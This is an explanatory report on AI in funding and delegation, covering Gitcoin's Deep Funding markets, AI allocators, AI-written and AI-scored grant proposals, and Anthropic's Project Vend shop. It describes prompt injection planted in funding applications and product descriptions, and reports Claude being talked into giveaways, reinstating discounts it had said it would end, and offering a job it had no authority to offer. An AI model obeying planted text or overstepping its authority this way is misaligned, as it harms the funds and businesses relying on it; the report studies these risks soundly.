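This is modest evidence that models can predict what jurors will decide. There were only ten traders, and the organisers also subsidised the other side of the market. They supplied about $44,000 so that traders always had someone to trade with, and got back about $38,000. They regard the $6,000 loss as the price of the information, assuming that trading brought the weights closer to the jurors' scores.

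In GG24, the market platform Seer offered trading credits to successful model builders, who could keep any profit and had to return only what was left after a loss. This attracts traders who have skill but no money, but it also removes the penalty for being wrong, and that penalty was a main argument for using a market. For example, a builder could bet $500 in credits with an even chance of doubling it or losing it all. The builder's average profit would be $250, compared with zero for someone betting their own money.

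The GG24 contest ran alongside the market. It scored each entry by adding up the absolute differences between its weights and the jurors' weights. Half of that sum is the share of the money that would go to the wrong projects, judged by the jurors' weights. One entrant, whose account appears in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, reduced the error from 0.43 to 0.26 over about three months, which lowered the misdirected share from about 21% to 13%. The entrant had tuned the model against the public leaderboard, so its error on unseen judgments was probably higher.

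On 3 June 2026 the organisers released the jurors' weights for 50 of the 98 projects. The same entrant copied those weights, gave the other 48 projects almost nothing, and took first place on the leaderboard with an error close to zero. If the fund had used this entry, those 48 projects would have shared less than a tenth of a cent. The low weights didn't hurt the entrant's score because the leaderboard covered only the published projects. The organisers kept other judgments for the final ranking, which entrants were still waiting for when the contest closed on 19 June. The operators had said the market would settle only after Gitcoin's next round, GG25, whereas the quadratic part of GG24 was due to pay out by mid-November 2025.

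Another entrant applied PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by their links, to the dependency graph. The scores had a slight negative correlation (−0.13) with the jurors' weights. Jurors gave the highest weights to programs that run the network and to technical specifications, which few other projects depend on in code, and only moderate weights to widely used cryptographic libraries. The correlation is weak, but it suggests that a project's place in the graph does not predict how much jurors will value it.

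Another entrant found that language models could identify why a project mattered but not how much, and tended to overestimate the value of projects in categories that sounded important. The entrant relied on the jurors' comparisons where they existed and reviewed the remaining 39 projects by hand.

AI seems to have been most useful one level down, where projects pass money to their dependencies. Niemerg's agent searched each project's code and cut 13,099 possible links to 5,314 that mattered, at a cost of about $10–15. A language model then compared the dependencies in pairs, and maintainers reviewed the list. Several said the AI had identified the top three to five dependencies correctly in nearly every case, and they typically corrected only four to seven entries. However, seeing a list that was already filled in may have made them more inclined to agree.

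### Electing an AI allocator

DeepGov, an experiment during Gitcoin's previous round in spring 2025, let people choose between AI allocators with different values. *GG23 DeepGov* introduces three "AI politicians": Grant (the "Gitcoin Communist"), Luna (the "Open Source Capitalist") and Panda (the "Regenerator"). The organisers wrote a constitution for each from a community survey. Each agent read all the applications and published its own division of the money, and voters would elect one to manage a $25,000 pool.

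Under the rules in *DeepGov Phase 3*, each voter needed a Passport score above 15 and started with 100 credits, plus five for each dollar of past Gitcoin donations. Voting was quadratic, so casting *n* votes for a candidate used *n*² credits. Someone who had never donated could cast 10 votes for one candidate, while someone who had donated $1,000 had 5,100 credits, enough for 71 votes. The organisers extended the deadline to 4 May 2025 but did not add the result to their announcement.

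In an election like this, voters only have to choose between values, which they can do without studying every project. But the organisers chose the candidates, and one reader asked where the decentralist candidate was. Electing a single winner also means that votes for the other candidates don't affect how the fund is divided. Suppose Grant wins with 40% of the votes and would give a project $2,000, Luna gets 35% and would give it $500, and Panda gets 25% and would give it $1,000. The project gets $2,000, but it would get $1,225 if the three plans were averaged by vote share.

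Polygon, another blockchain network, used AI to select individual grants. According to the *Tenfold Polybrain S2 Grant Program Thread*, the final five teams could each earn 40,000 POL, Polygon's currency, by reaching agreed milestones. The organisers published the applications and the AI's evaluations. They reported a lot of success in spotting fraud and finding good applications that people had overlooked.

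However, five of the top ten teams dropped out, for reasons including fraud that the AI's screening had evidently missed, a legal structure too complicated for the identity checks, and changes of plan. Among the teams that remained, Reframe Megamind received only half its grant, because the price of POL collapsed and put its remaining milestones out of reach. A better choice of team wouldn't have prevented that. No human panel judged the same applications, so the results can't show whether the AI chose better than people would have.

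### Buterin's warning and his alternative

In September 2025 Buterin warned against letting a single AI allocate funding. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025) reports his argument that people would put a jailbreak (text that makes a model ignore its rules) and "gimme all the money" in as many places as they could. This is prompt injection, and applicants could easily hide it in their funding applications.

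Giveth, a donation platform, was already trying something similar in its Causes programme. Donors give to a bundle of 5 to 50 projects, and an AI agent periodically divides the money among the most active and effective ones (*Causes QF Round Results & Wrap-up*, 2025). Giveth verifies the projects and a person selects each bundle, so a stranger can't just add a project and ask for money. The people running a project already in the bundle could still try to influence the agent.

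Buterin proposes an alternative he calls "info finance". Anyone can enter a model in an open market, and a human jury evaluates the models. A cheater then has to fool several models, and other participants can make money by noticing when one has gone wrong. Deep Funding is an attempt to put this into practice.

Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the crypto project EigenLayer, objected that jailbreaks were a temporary problem that developers would soon solve. The shopping simulation by Bansal and colleagues gives his view some support, since one of the newer models resisted nearly every attempt at manipulation. But a fund would still lose a lot of money in the rare attack that worked. Another commenter suggested using code to limit what an AI allocator can do. A cap of $10,000 per project, like the one in the quadratic round, would limit the loss from each successful attack.

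An open market also gives less protection if the models share weaknesses. Some GG24 entrants relied on language models for part of their estimates, so a trick that fooled a popular model might affect several entries at once. Projects could also try to influence the jurors. Verdict, the software Niemerg built for GG24, shows jurors AI-written summaries based partly on each project's own description. Niemerg told the model to avoid promotional language, but a project could still plant text in its description meant for the summariser.

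### Too few jurors, and three people above them

Buterin's scheme depends on human judgments, and GG24's operators struggled to collect them. They reported about 500 evaluations from 50 evaluators, while Niemerg counted about 50 logins but only about 20 people who completed the process. About 200 of the reported evaluations compared pairs of main projects, out of 4,753 possible pairs. Another 50 concerned originality, so at least 48 of the 98 projects had no originality judgment.

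Better software didn't solve the problem of collecting judgments. Buterin shared the launch announcement, but most of the data came from direct messages to people the organisers knew and from sessions in which Devansh Mehta, the programme lead, sat with maintainers. Niemerg recommends paying a project only if someone connected with it has completed the evaluation. That would produce more judgments, from well-informed people. But the projects' weights add up to 1, so a maintainer who marks down a rival increases the share left for everyone else, including their own project.

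Verdict also shows jurors an answer suggested by Nalla-1, a model that Niemerg built using Gasquez's weights and instructed to depart from them less than 10% of the time. If jurors rely on these suggestions, traders will partly be forecasting Nalla-1's output. A trader who could reproduce Gasquez's weights would then do well whether or not those weights were right.

A committee decides which of the jurors' judgments have good enough reasons to count when the market settles. Its temporary members were Mehta, Andrew Coathup and Conor Svenson, who could add others by a vote of two to one. Coathup and Svenson belong to the Dev Tools Guild, whose repositories were in the trial and so carried over into GG24. Nothing suggests that they misused the position, and the operators acknowledged that the committee held significant power and asked for advice on a better design. But with so few judgments,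 rejecting one could remove the only human opinion on a project's originality. Traders would have a reason to predict the committee's tastes as well as the jurors'.

### How liquidity changes the answer

Liquidity is the money that someone puts into a market so that traders can always buy and sell. The operators admit that it has too much influence on the final weights: with too much, prices hardly move, and with too little, they swing wildly. A standard formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, shows why. The cost of raising a token's price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is:

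cost = *b* × ln((1 − *p*₀) ÷ (1 − *p*₁))

Here *b* measures the market's depth, which grows with the money its organiser supplies. Suppose a project with a $35,000 share has an originality price of 0.5, and one trader with $500 knows that jurors will score its originality at 0.8. The trader buys UP until the price reaches 0.8 or the $500 runs out.

| Depth (*b*) | Cost of reaching 0.8 | Final price | Amount the project keeps |
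|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $92 | 0.80 | $28,000 |
| 1,000 | $916 | 0.70 | $24,400 |
| 10,000 | $9,163 | 0.52 | $18,400 |

The project and the trader's information are the same in every row, but the project's funding varies by almost $10,000. In a shallow market, someone with bad information, or a project buying its own tokens, could move the price just as easily.

GG24 used a different formula, but the operators describe the same effect, in which prices stay near where they started when a market has little trading for its depth. They suggest trying a version whose depth adjusts to the amount of trading. GG24's starting weights for the main projects came from the trial's winning model, so with only $1,500 in trades, that model may have decided more of the division than the traders did.

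### What would count as a good division?

Kannan's other objection to Buterin was that nobody ever learns which project was the best one to support. A market on what to fund therefore has no official result to settle it, as an election market does. Deep Funding gets around this by having jurors supply the answer. Traders can then win or lose money on it, but even a perfect forecast of the jurors' answer would repeat any mistakes they made.

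A model can learn to reproduce past decisions, including poor ones. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* describes a proposal for "shadow rounds", in which a model trained on an earlier funding round estimates what a new project would have received. The winning models in the GG23 challenge relied heavily on how many contributors a project had and how much those contributors had given in the past. A shadow round could therefore favour well-known projects for the same reasons as the original round, even with no donors taking part.

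Gasquez asks why the fund needs a market if the jurors' comparisons already connect all the projects and could determine the payments directly. This objection is strong for the 98 main projects, because a few hundred more comparisons might improve the weights more than trading would, and the subsidy money could pay jurors instead. The case for models or traders is better for the thousands of dependencies, which no jury could cover.

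A fund could test this without knowing any project's true value. It could withhold the judgments of a new group of jurors, then compare them with four ways of dividing the money: equal shares, the first jury's comparisons alone, the best model and the market prices. If the market predicted the new jurors' judgments no better than the first jury's comparisons did, the fund would have little reason to pay for it. The test wouldn't show whether either group of jurors was right. To find out, the fund would have to follow the projects for years and check, for example, whether funded projects fixed more security flaws than similar unfunded ones.

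## What happens to research grants when agents write and score the applications?

Most research funders choose projects by peer review. A few experts in the field score each proposal, and a panel usually decides the final ranking and funds from the top until the money runs out. The experts can read only a limited number of proposals, and the weeks it took to write one used to keep submissions down. An agent can now read a funder's criteria, a researcher's papers and past winning proposals, then write a proposal and submit it.

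Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) collected application numbers from 12 research funders and published their analysis in *Nature* in 2026. Applications were 17% higher in 2024 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and 57% higher in 2025, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* They grew by about a third in 2025 alone. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

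Suppose a funder makes 100 awards and receives 500 applications, so that 20% succeed. If applications rise by 57% and the budget stays the same, it receives 785, and the success rate becomes:

100 ÷ 785 = 12.7%

At three reviews per application, the funder also needs 2,355 reviews instead of 1,500 to make the same 100 awards. A researcher who used to win one grant for every five applications now has to send nearly eight to win one. An agent makes the extra applications easy to write, and they push the success rate down again.

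A researcher writing in Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* fears this spiral. The researcher gave an AI the title and aim of a failed application and, after only about twenty more prompts, had a draft they thought could win funding with some polishing. This is one applicant's opinion of one draft, but it suggests that a plausible proposal now takes little work.

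### Why applications are rising

Rees and Wilsdon wrote that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" whether or how AI use explains the changes (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, 2026). Wilsdon thinks AI probably accounts for a significant part of them, because the sharp increases began soon after ChatGPT's release. But other things also changed in those years.

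The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, which give early-career researchers about €1.5 million over five years. That was 60% more than the 4,807 in the previous round, and the projected success rate fell from 8.8% to 4.8%, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). The planned number of grants also fell, from 421 to 373. That cut alone would have lowered the success rate to 7.8%, while the extra applications alone would have lowered it to 5.5%.

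The ERC had also opened the scheme to more people. Researchers could previously apply between two and seven years after their PhD, and they can now apply at any time in the first ten years, which doubles the window. Applicants from abroad are a less likely explanation for the growth, because applications from outside the EU and its associated countries rose by 41.5%, less than the total, according to The Brussels Times' *EU triples research funding to €1.85b as global scientists flock to EU*. They matter much more for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, where applications from outside Europe's research system rose by 149% in two years and made up over 40% of the record 21,627 in 2026. That rise accounts for roughly half of the growth in fellowship applications.

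Growth in applications from established researchers has slowed. The ERC (2026) received 3,458 applications for its Advanced Grants, 3.9% more than the year before, after a rise of about 31% in 2025. Applications for its mid-career grants fell slightly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*. These researchers had the same AI tools as everyone else, and the tools were improving, so easier writing can't be the only thing that affects how many people apply.

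Mari Moora, a vice rector at the University of Tartu who has served on an ERC panel, told ERR News that she had recently reviewed many more applications that seemed to be written by AI (*Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*). She recognised them because they were dull and had no original ideas. This method would miss good AI-written proposals.

### When good writing costs nothing

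Suppose a funder receives 400 applications, of which 100 contain a strong idea. Before AI, 80 of the strong applications and 60 of the other 300 were well written. A well-written application then had a 57% chance of being strong (80 out of 140), and a badly written one had an 8% chance (20 out of 260). If an agent polishes all 400, a well-written application has a 25% chance of being strong, the same as one the reviewer hasn't read.

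Rees and Wilsdon call this "quality compression". In their data, 5% of applications fell short of the funder's quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. Rees said at a seminar, covered in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), that the weakest applications are getting better while the best are not, so it is harder to tell an excellent idea from one that is just OK. Moora, by contrast, saw no improvement in average scientific quality. Both could be right, because a proposal can meet every formal requirement without containing a better idea.

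Losing this signal also has an advantage. Good prose partly reflected whether the applicant was a native speaker or had a university office to edit the draft, and neither is strong evidence about the science.

### Closer to what won last year

The best evidence on what AI does to proposals comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August. Two large US universities gave the team every proposal their researchers had sent to the National Institutes of Health (NIH, about 4,100) and the National Science Foundation (NSF, about 1,600) for projects due to start between 2021 and 2025. These included unsuccessful proposals, which funders normally keep secret. The team added the public abstracts of about 131,000 grants that the two agencies had awarded.

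To estimate how much of an abstract AI had written or edited, Qian and colleagues counted words. They took abstracts from 2021, before language models were in wide use, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, so they knew how often each word appeared in human and in AI-modified text. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of rewritten ones. If it turns up in 1.4% of the sentences in newer abstracts, the best estimate is that AI modified 10% of them:

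0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

The method combines such evidence from many words. It showed a sharp rise in traces of AI from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no trace of AI and the other with traces in roughly 10–15% of sentences. The main results held when the team used Claude, Gemini or Llama for the rewriting.

The team then ranked the abstracts by distinctiveness, measured as how much their content differed from what the same agency had funded the year before. They compared each investigator's proposals with the same person's other proposals, so differences between bold and cautious scientists couldn't explain the result. Grants with heavy AI use (the 75th percentile) ranked about five points lower for distinctiveness than grants with light use (the 25th percentile) at the NSF, and about four points lower at the NIH. Rewriting the 2021 abstracts with AI had hardly changed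 their distinctiveness, so the difference seems to lie in the ideas and not only in the wording.

Heavy AI use in applications was associated with a success rate about four percentage points higher at the NIH, but with no detectable difference at the NSF. NIH grants with heavy use also produced about 5% more publications, though not significantly more highly cited ones. Qian and colleagues suggest that the NIH may favour safe projects that reliably produce papers, but they didn't test this.

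These findings don't show that AI makes ideas more conventional, although Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports them that way. Scientists may use AI more for routine projects and write the daring proposals themselves. The sample covers only two universities, and the method detects only AI's influence on the abstract, so it would miss cases where an agent suggested the idea and a person wrote it up without AI.

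A four-point advantage helps one applicant, but applicants can't all have it while the budget stays the same. In Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), Qian worries that what helps each scientist also makes their ideas converge. If he is right, scientists could all end up with the same chances of funding as before and a narrower range of projects.

### How well models score proposals

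If agents lead to many more applications, funders will want software to read them. Three papers from 2026 tested how well language models do this. Proposals are confidential, so all three used models small enough to run on secure computers. Two of the papers report rank correlations, which are 1 if two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested six models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are public under Sweden's freedom of information law. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used these applications in 1997 to show that women had needed to be much more productive than men to get the same scores. Each model scored every proposal five times, and the averaged scores had a mean correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores.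 The highest correlation, 0.33, came from Google's Gemma 3 27B when given only titles and summaries. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were guessing from patterns, because they did about equally well without the main text. The researchers removed personal information from the applications, so the test couldn't show whether models would repeat the bias against women.

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on recent proposals in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, gave them 2,267 applications from 2023 to two of its councils, one for economic and social research and one for engineering and physical sciences (EPSRC). They averaged each proposal's score over ten differently worded prompts, and Gemma was again the best of six models.

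| Comparison | Sweden, 1994 | UK, first reviewers | UK, panel members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model and the experts' average | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Best model and a single expert | – | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Experts with one another | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The Swedish figure of 0.62 compares whole panels and is based on only 26 proposals that went to two panels. UK panel members had read the first reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, so part of their agreement probably comes from reading the same reports. The fairest comparison is therefore between the model and the first reviewers, where 0.19 isn't far below 0.24.

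A model could match reviewers' shared judgement more closely than the correlation of 0.24 between reviewers might suggest. Suppose each reviewer's score is that shared judgement plus personal noise. One reviewer's correlation with the shared judgement is then the square root of 0.24, or about 0.49. Gemma's correlation with a single reviewer is 0.19, so its correlation with the shared judgement is 0.19 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.39. By this estimate, Gemma is slightly worse than a single human reviewer but costs almost nothing to use, and a better model could outperform one. The shared judgement may still include prejudices, such as a preference for fashionable topics.

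Thelwall and colleagues calculate that, if the reviewers' average is right, someone using Gemma's scores to pick the better of two proposals would be correct 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The models saw only two sections of each application, which probably made their scores less accurate.

### Faults planted on purpose

A model that agrees with reviewers may still miss what is wrong with a proposal. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, took six real computer science proposals to the EPSRC and damaged them in 42 ways, one at a time. They inflated budgets, removed key staff, shortened timetables and deleted the explanations of abbreviations. A small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, then reviewed the damaged versions in three ways: reading the whole proposal at once, going through it in groups of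 sections, or playing five reviewers with different priorities and combining their opinions.

Overall, the reviews caught 21.2% of the faults. Reviewing section by section caught the most, about 29%, while the other two methods each caught about 17%, even though the imitation panel used far more computing power. The panel was also the least consistent, giving the same proposal quite different scores on different runs. About half of the variation in the section-by-section scores reflected real differences between versions, compared with 14% or less for the other methods.

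The model caught about 41% of mismatches between the proposal and the funder's call but only 6% of faults in clarity, and it never flagged an unexplained abbreviation. Thorne and colleagues think that language models fill in gaps instead of flagging them. Experienced reviewers often complain about unclear writing, but a model that can make sense of unclear text may be a poor judge of whether people will understand it.

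Six proposals from one university are too few for firm conclusions, and GPT-OSS-20B is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Human reviewers didn't take the same test, so nobody knows how many of the 42 faults they would have caught.

### How often do human reviewers agree?

Human review is a low bar in some respects. Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj, in *Silicon Reviewers*, put the agreement between reviewers at a kappa of around 0.17. Kappa measures how much more often two people agree than they would by chance:

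kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each support 20 out of 100 proposals. If they chose at random, they would both support 4 and both reject 64, agreeing on 68. With a kappa of 0.17, they agree on about 73 and both support about 7, only 3 more than by chance. Renganathan and colleagues add that a quarter of funding decisions would reverse with different reviewers.

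The unreliability of human reviewers doesn't justify replacing them with an equally unreliable model. Human reviewers make different mistakes from one another, so a funder can average some of them out by asking more people. One model that scores every proposal makes the same mistakes on all of them, and applicants can learn what those mistakes are. Using several models may help only a little, because those in the Swedish test agreed with one another (0.34) more than with the experts (0.22). Qian and colleagues found that AI-assisted proposals look more like past winners. Rees fears that if agents both write and review, the system will measure how well agents imitate what funders have rewarded before. Nobody has yet tested this directly.

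### Triage at La Caixa

The Spanish foundation "la Caixa", which funds biomedical research, already uses language models to screen proposals. As Sandström and Thelwall describe it, the process works as follows:

1. Models score every proposal.
2. Two human experts take a quick look at the proposals with the lowest scores.
3. If both experts also judge a proposal weak, the foundation rejects it without a full review.
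4. Every other proposal goes on to three detailed expert reviews.

The model can't reject a proposal by itself, and it plays no part in choosing the winners. If it wrongly flags a good proposal, either expert can send it on to full review. If it misses a bad one, the foundation loses only the time spent on a full review. The remaining danger is that the experts, knowing the model has flagged a proposal, go along with its judgment.

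The savings so far are small. Suppose the foundation gets 700 proposals, the models flag 100, and the experts confirm 60 of them. Skipping those 60 saves 180 full reviews, but the experts have to do 200 quick ones. If a quick review takes a quarter of the time, the net saving equals 130 full reviews out of 2,100, or about 6%.

Triage also becomes less useful as writing improves, because fewer applications fall below a funder's threshold. If only 5% do, as in the 2025 figures from Rees and Wilsdon, even a perfect filter could remove only 5% of applications.

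### What funders allow

La Caixa is unusual among funders. Thorne and colleagues report that funders increasingly let applicants use AI for brainstorming, structure and language editing but strictly prohibit reviewers from using it. They warn that this mismatch will lead to worse reviews or longer waits. UKRI has opened up data on as many as 2,000 proposals so that researchers can test whether generative AI could reduce the workload, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*.

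Funders have different rules on applicants' use of AI. In July 2025 the NIH announced that it would not accept applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own work, though it allows limited help. The NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI and holds them responsible for accuracy and originality. According to the Australian Academy of Science, Australia's two main research councils each allow applicants to use AI if the information is accurate.

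Rees thinks bans can't be enforced because detection tools wrongly flag too many people. Qian and colleagues' word counts can estimate how common AI writing is across thousands of abstracts, but they would be weak evidence against any one applicant. Most of the NIH proposals in that study predate the 2025 rule, so the study doesn't show whether the rule has changed anything.

### Fewer applications

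The simplest remedy is an application cap. The ERC's 2027 rules normally allow each applicant one proposal, according to the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*. Applications for Starting Grants still rose by 60% because more people applied, which a cap per person doesn't prevent. A limit per university would reduce the total, but universities would then have to make the first selection themselves. A fee, like the charges some marketplaces may put on messages, would favour applicants whose universities could pay it.

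Resubmission bans keep out people whose recent applications failed. In April 2026 the ERC announced that it would extend its existing bans by a year. Its president, Maria Leptin, said its 91 panels had worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each, but some now had more than 250. She said that asking researchers to wait until their ideas were ready had made little difference. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter against the change. According to Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures*, they objected that it would apply retroactively to people who had applied in 2024 and 2025 without knowing the risk. Critics also feared that it would discourage bold ideas.

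Thirteen days after the announcement, the ERC withdrew the extension for most of its grants. It kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants, which go to small teams, and left the rules for 2028 open. The older bans still apply, so someone whose Starting Grant proposal got a C, the lowest mark, in the first stage in 2025 or 2026 can't apply in 2027. Given how often reviewers disagree, some of these people were probably unlucky. Researchers who risk years of exclusion for a low mark also have a good reason to propose something safe, which would add to the convergence that worries Qian.

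The letter suggested shorter proposals for the first stage. That would save reading time, though an agent can write a short proposal even faster than a long one.

### Other ways to choose

In a partial lottery, reviewers select a group of good proposals and the funder draws the winners at random. Reviewers don't have to separate the 100th best proposal from the 101st, which nobody can do reliably, and applicants can't tailor a proposal to win the draw. But reviewers still have to read every proposal first. If the only requirement is a basic quality threshold and 95% of proposals pass it, the lottery covers nearly everyone and applicants who submit the most proposals have the best odds, so the funder would also need to limit how many each applicant can submit.

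Tom Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, accepts that two panels who see the same proposals agree only slightly more than chance would predict, but he thinks improving evaluation is as legitimate a response as drawing lots. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that model scores might replace the draw, since the scores are right 57–61% of the time, which is better than a coin toss. But applicants could then write for the model, which might erase its small advantage. Renganathan and colleagues propose testing such schemes on AI agents trained to imitate real reviewers before anyone uses them to award real money. They admit that the agents may not capture how people behave as a group in a meeting, and that a simulation can't show which projects would have produced good science.

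Rees and Wilsdon suggest that funders judge the person rather than the proposal, using AI to build a profile of each applicant's past work. The profile would cover the impact of their publications, their collaborations, the range of their methods and how their career has developed. The funder could then check whether that record supports the claims in the application. An agent can invent a research plan much more easily than ten years of published results. One objection, which RoRI also raises, is that profiles favour people who have already had funding, and disadvantage newcomers and those at less prestigious institutions. Profiles would be especially hard to use for the ERC's Starting Grants, which are now open to people who have only just finished their PhD.

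Block grants remove the need to write or review proposals to the funder, because each university receives a sum set by a formula and divides the money itself. The Australian Academy of Science points out that Australia's formulas still depend partly on publication metrics, which AI could make less reliable. For example, the extra papers from AI-assisted NIH grants would have raised a university's publication count but added few highly cited papers. Universities would also need some way to choose between their own researchers, who might send them agent-written proposals instead.

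Finally, applicants can review one another, so that the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. In the earlier example, 785 applicants who each reviewed three proposals would produce exactly the 2,355 reviews the funder needs. If the funder recruited reviewers in the usual way, it might have to ask more than 23,000 people, because nine out of ten refuse UKRI's requests, according to Sandström and Thelwall. But applicants gain by marking down their rivals, and the maintainers who scored one another's projects in Deep Funding had the same incentive. To prevent this, a funder could have the applicants in one competition review proposals from another, though they would know less about the subject. Some applicants would also have an agent write their reviews.

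Median Watch's *Beating the panel drum* responds to calls to bring back panels by arguing that changing the procedure doesn't create more grants. To fund 8.8% of its 7,710 Starting Grant applicants, the ERC would need about 305 more grants than planned, which would cost nearly €490 million at the planned average grant size. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced an extra €700 million for the ERC, but that money also has to pay for a new type of grant and for researchers who move to Europe. A higher success rate would also give more people a reason to apply the next year.

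## How much can safely be delegated to one agent, and who answers for its decisions?

La Caixa lets a model flag a weak grant proposal, but people decide whether to reject it. Anyone who uses an agent likewise has to decide what it may do without human approval, such as which purchases a company's agent may complete or which grants a foundation's agent may award, and up to what sum. They also need to know who pays for the agent's mistakes.

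### Four ways a delegation goes wrong

An agent may misread what its principal wants, as when an agent in Project Deal bought its user a duplicate of the snowboard he already owned. Vague instructions make this more likely. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* gives the example of the goal "resolve customer complaints quickly", which could mean explaining the returns policy, replacing the item or refunding the customer.

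An agent may also understand a request but handle the money badly. It might find the right printer for an office but pay $80 more than another shop charges, or promise a customer a price before checking what the product costs.

The company that supplies the agent may profit from steering its choices. Suppose a user asks for headphones under £100, and two equally good pairs cost £70 and £95. If the supplier earns an 8% commission, it gets £5.60 from the first pair and £7.60 from the second, so choosing the second earns the supplier £2 more and costs the user £25 more. The user may never notice, because the purchase is within the mandate.

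Regulators are watching Meta's agent Muse because of Meta's deals with retailers and travel companies, though the deals don't show that Muse favours those companies. Sarah Cardell, who heads the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), said it now needs to examine how Muse works in practice, LBC reports. A shop that runs its own assistant has a more obvious interest in what people buy. An Anthropic executive said that one partner's shopping agent had increased customers' basket sizes by about 30–35%, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches AI agent blueprints for retailers ahead of holiday shopping season*. The shop gains whether customers found more of what they needed or bought things they would otherwise have left.

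Finally, someone may manipulate the agent through the material it reads, such as a product page, an email or a grant application, or simply persuade it. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point said in July 2026 that its detections of longer malicious prompt injections had risen roughly fivefold. Some of that rise may come from better detection. Buterin warned against letting a single AI allocate funding because of this risk of manipulation. Mistakes caused by an attacker can be much more expensive than ordinary ones because the attacker chooses which mistake the agent makes.

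### Claude's first shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. Claude was told to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claude decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, message customers on Slack, keep notes and change prices at the checkout. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. Claude didn't know that Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler.

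The shop lost money, most steeply after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others joined in. Claude quoted prices without researching them, bought a lot of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discount codes and free items, including one of the cubes. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all its customers. On an item that costs $8 and sells for $10, that discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claude said it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days.

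Claude also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, so it could resist some kinds of pressure.

Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree with customers. It also blamed a lack of business tools, an explanation it tested in the second phase.

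### What improved the results

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) update describes a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, ran the shop. Claude got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also create payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

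Anthropic considers requiring Claude to follow procedures one of the most effective changes. Before answering a request for a new product, Claude had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Customers got higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions, but it helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those gave up the full price. The chief executive rejected more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A separate agent for custom T-shirts and other merchandise worked better, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of work.

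Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, and its employees had tired of haggling, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

Claude still couldn't pay for anything without checking with a person, but much of the remaining trouble came from what it promised. It was ready to fix a price for a large amount of onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. It had no authority to hire anyone, but it offered an employee a job as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* test the system, they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

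### From a fridge to a three-year lease

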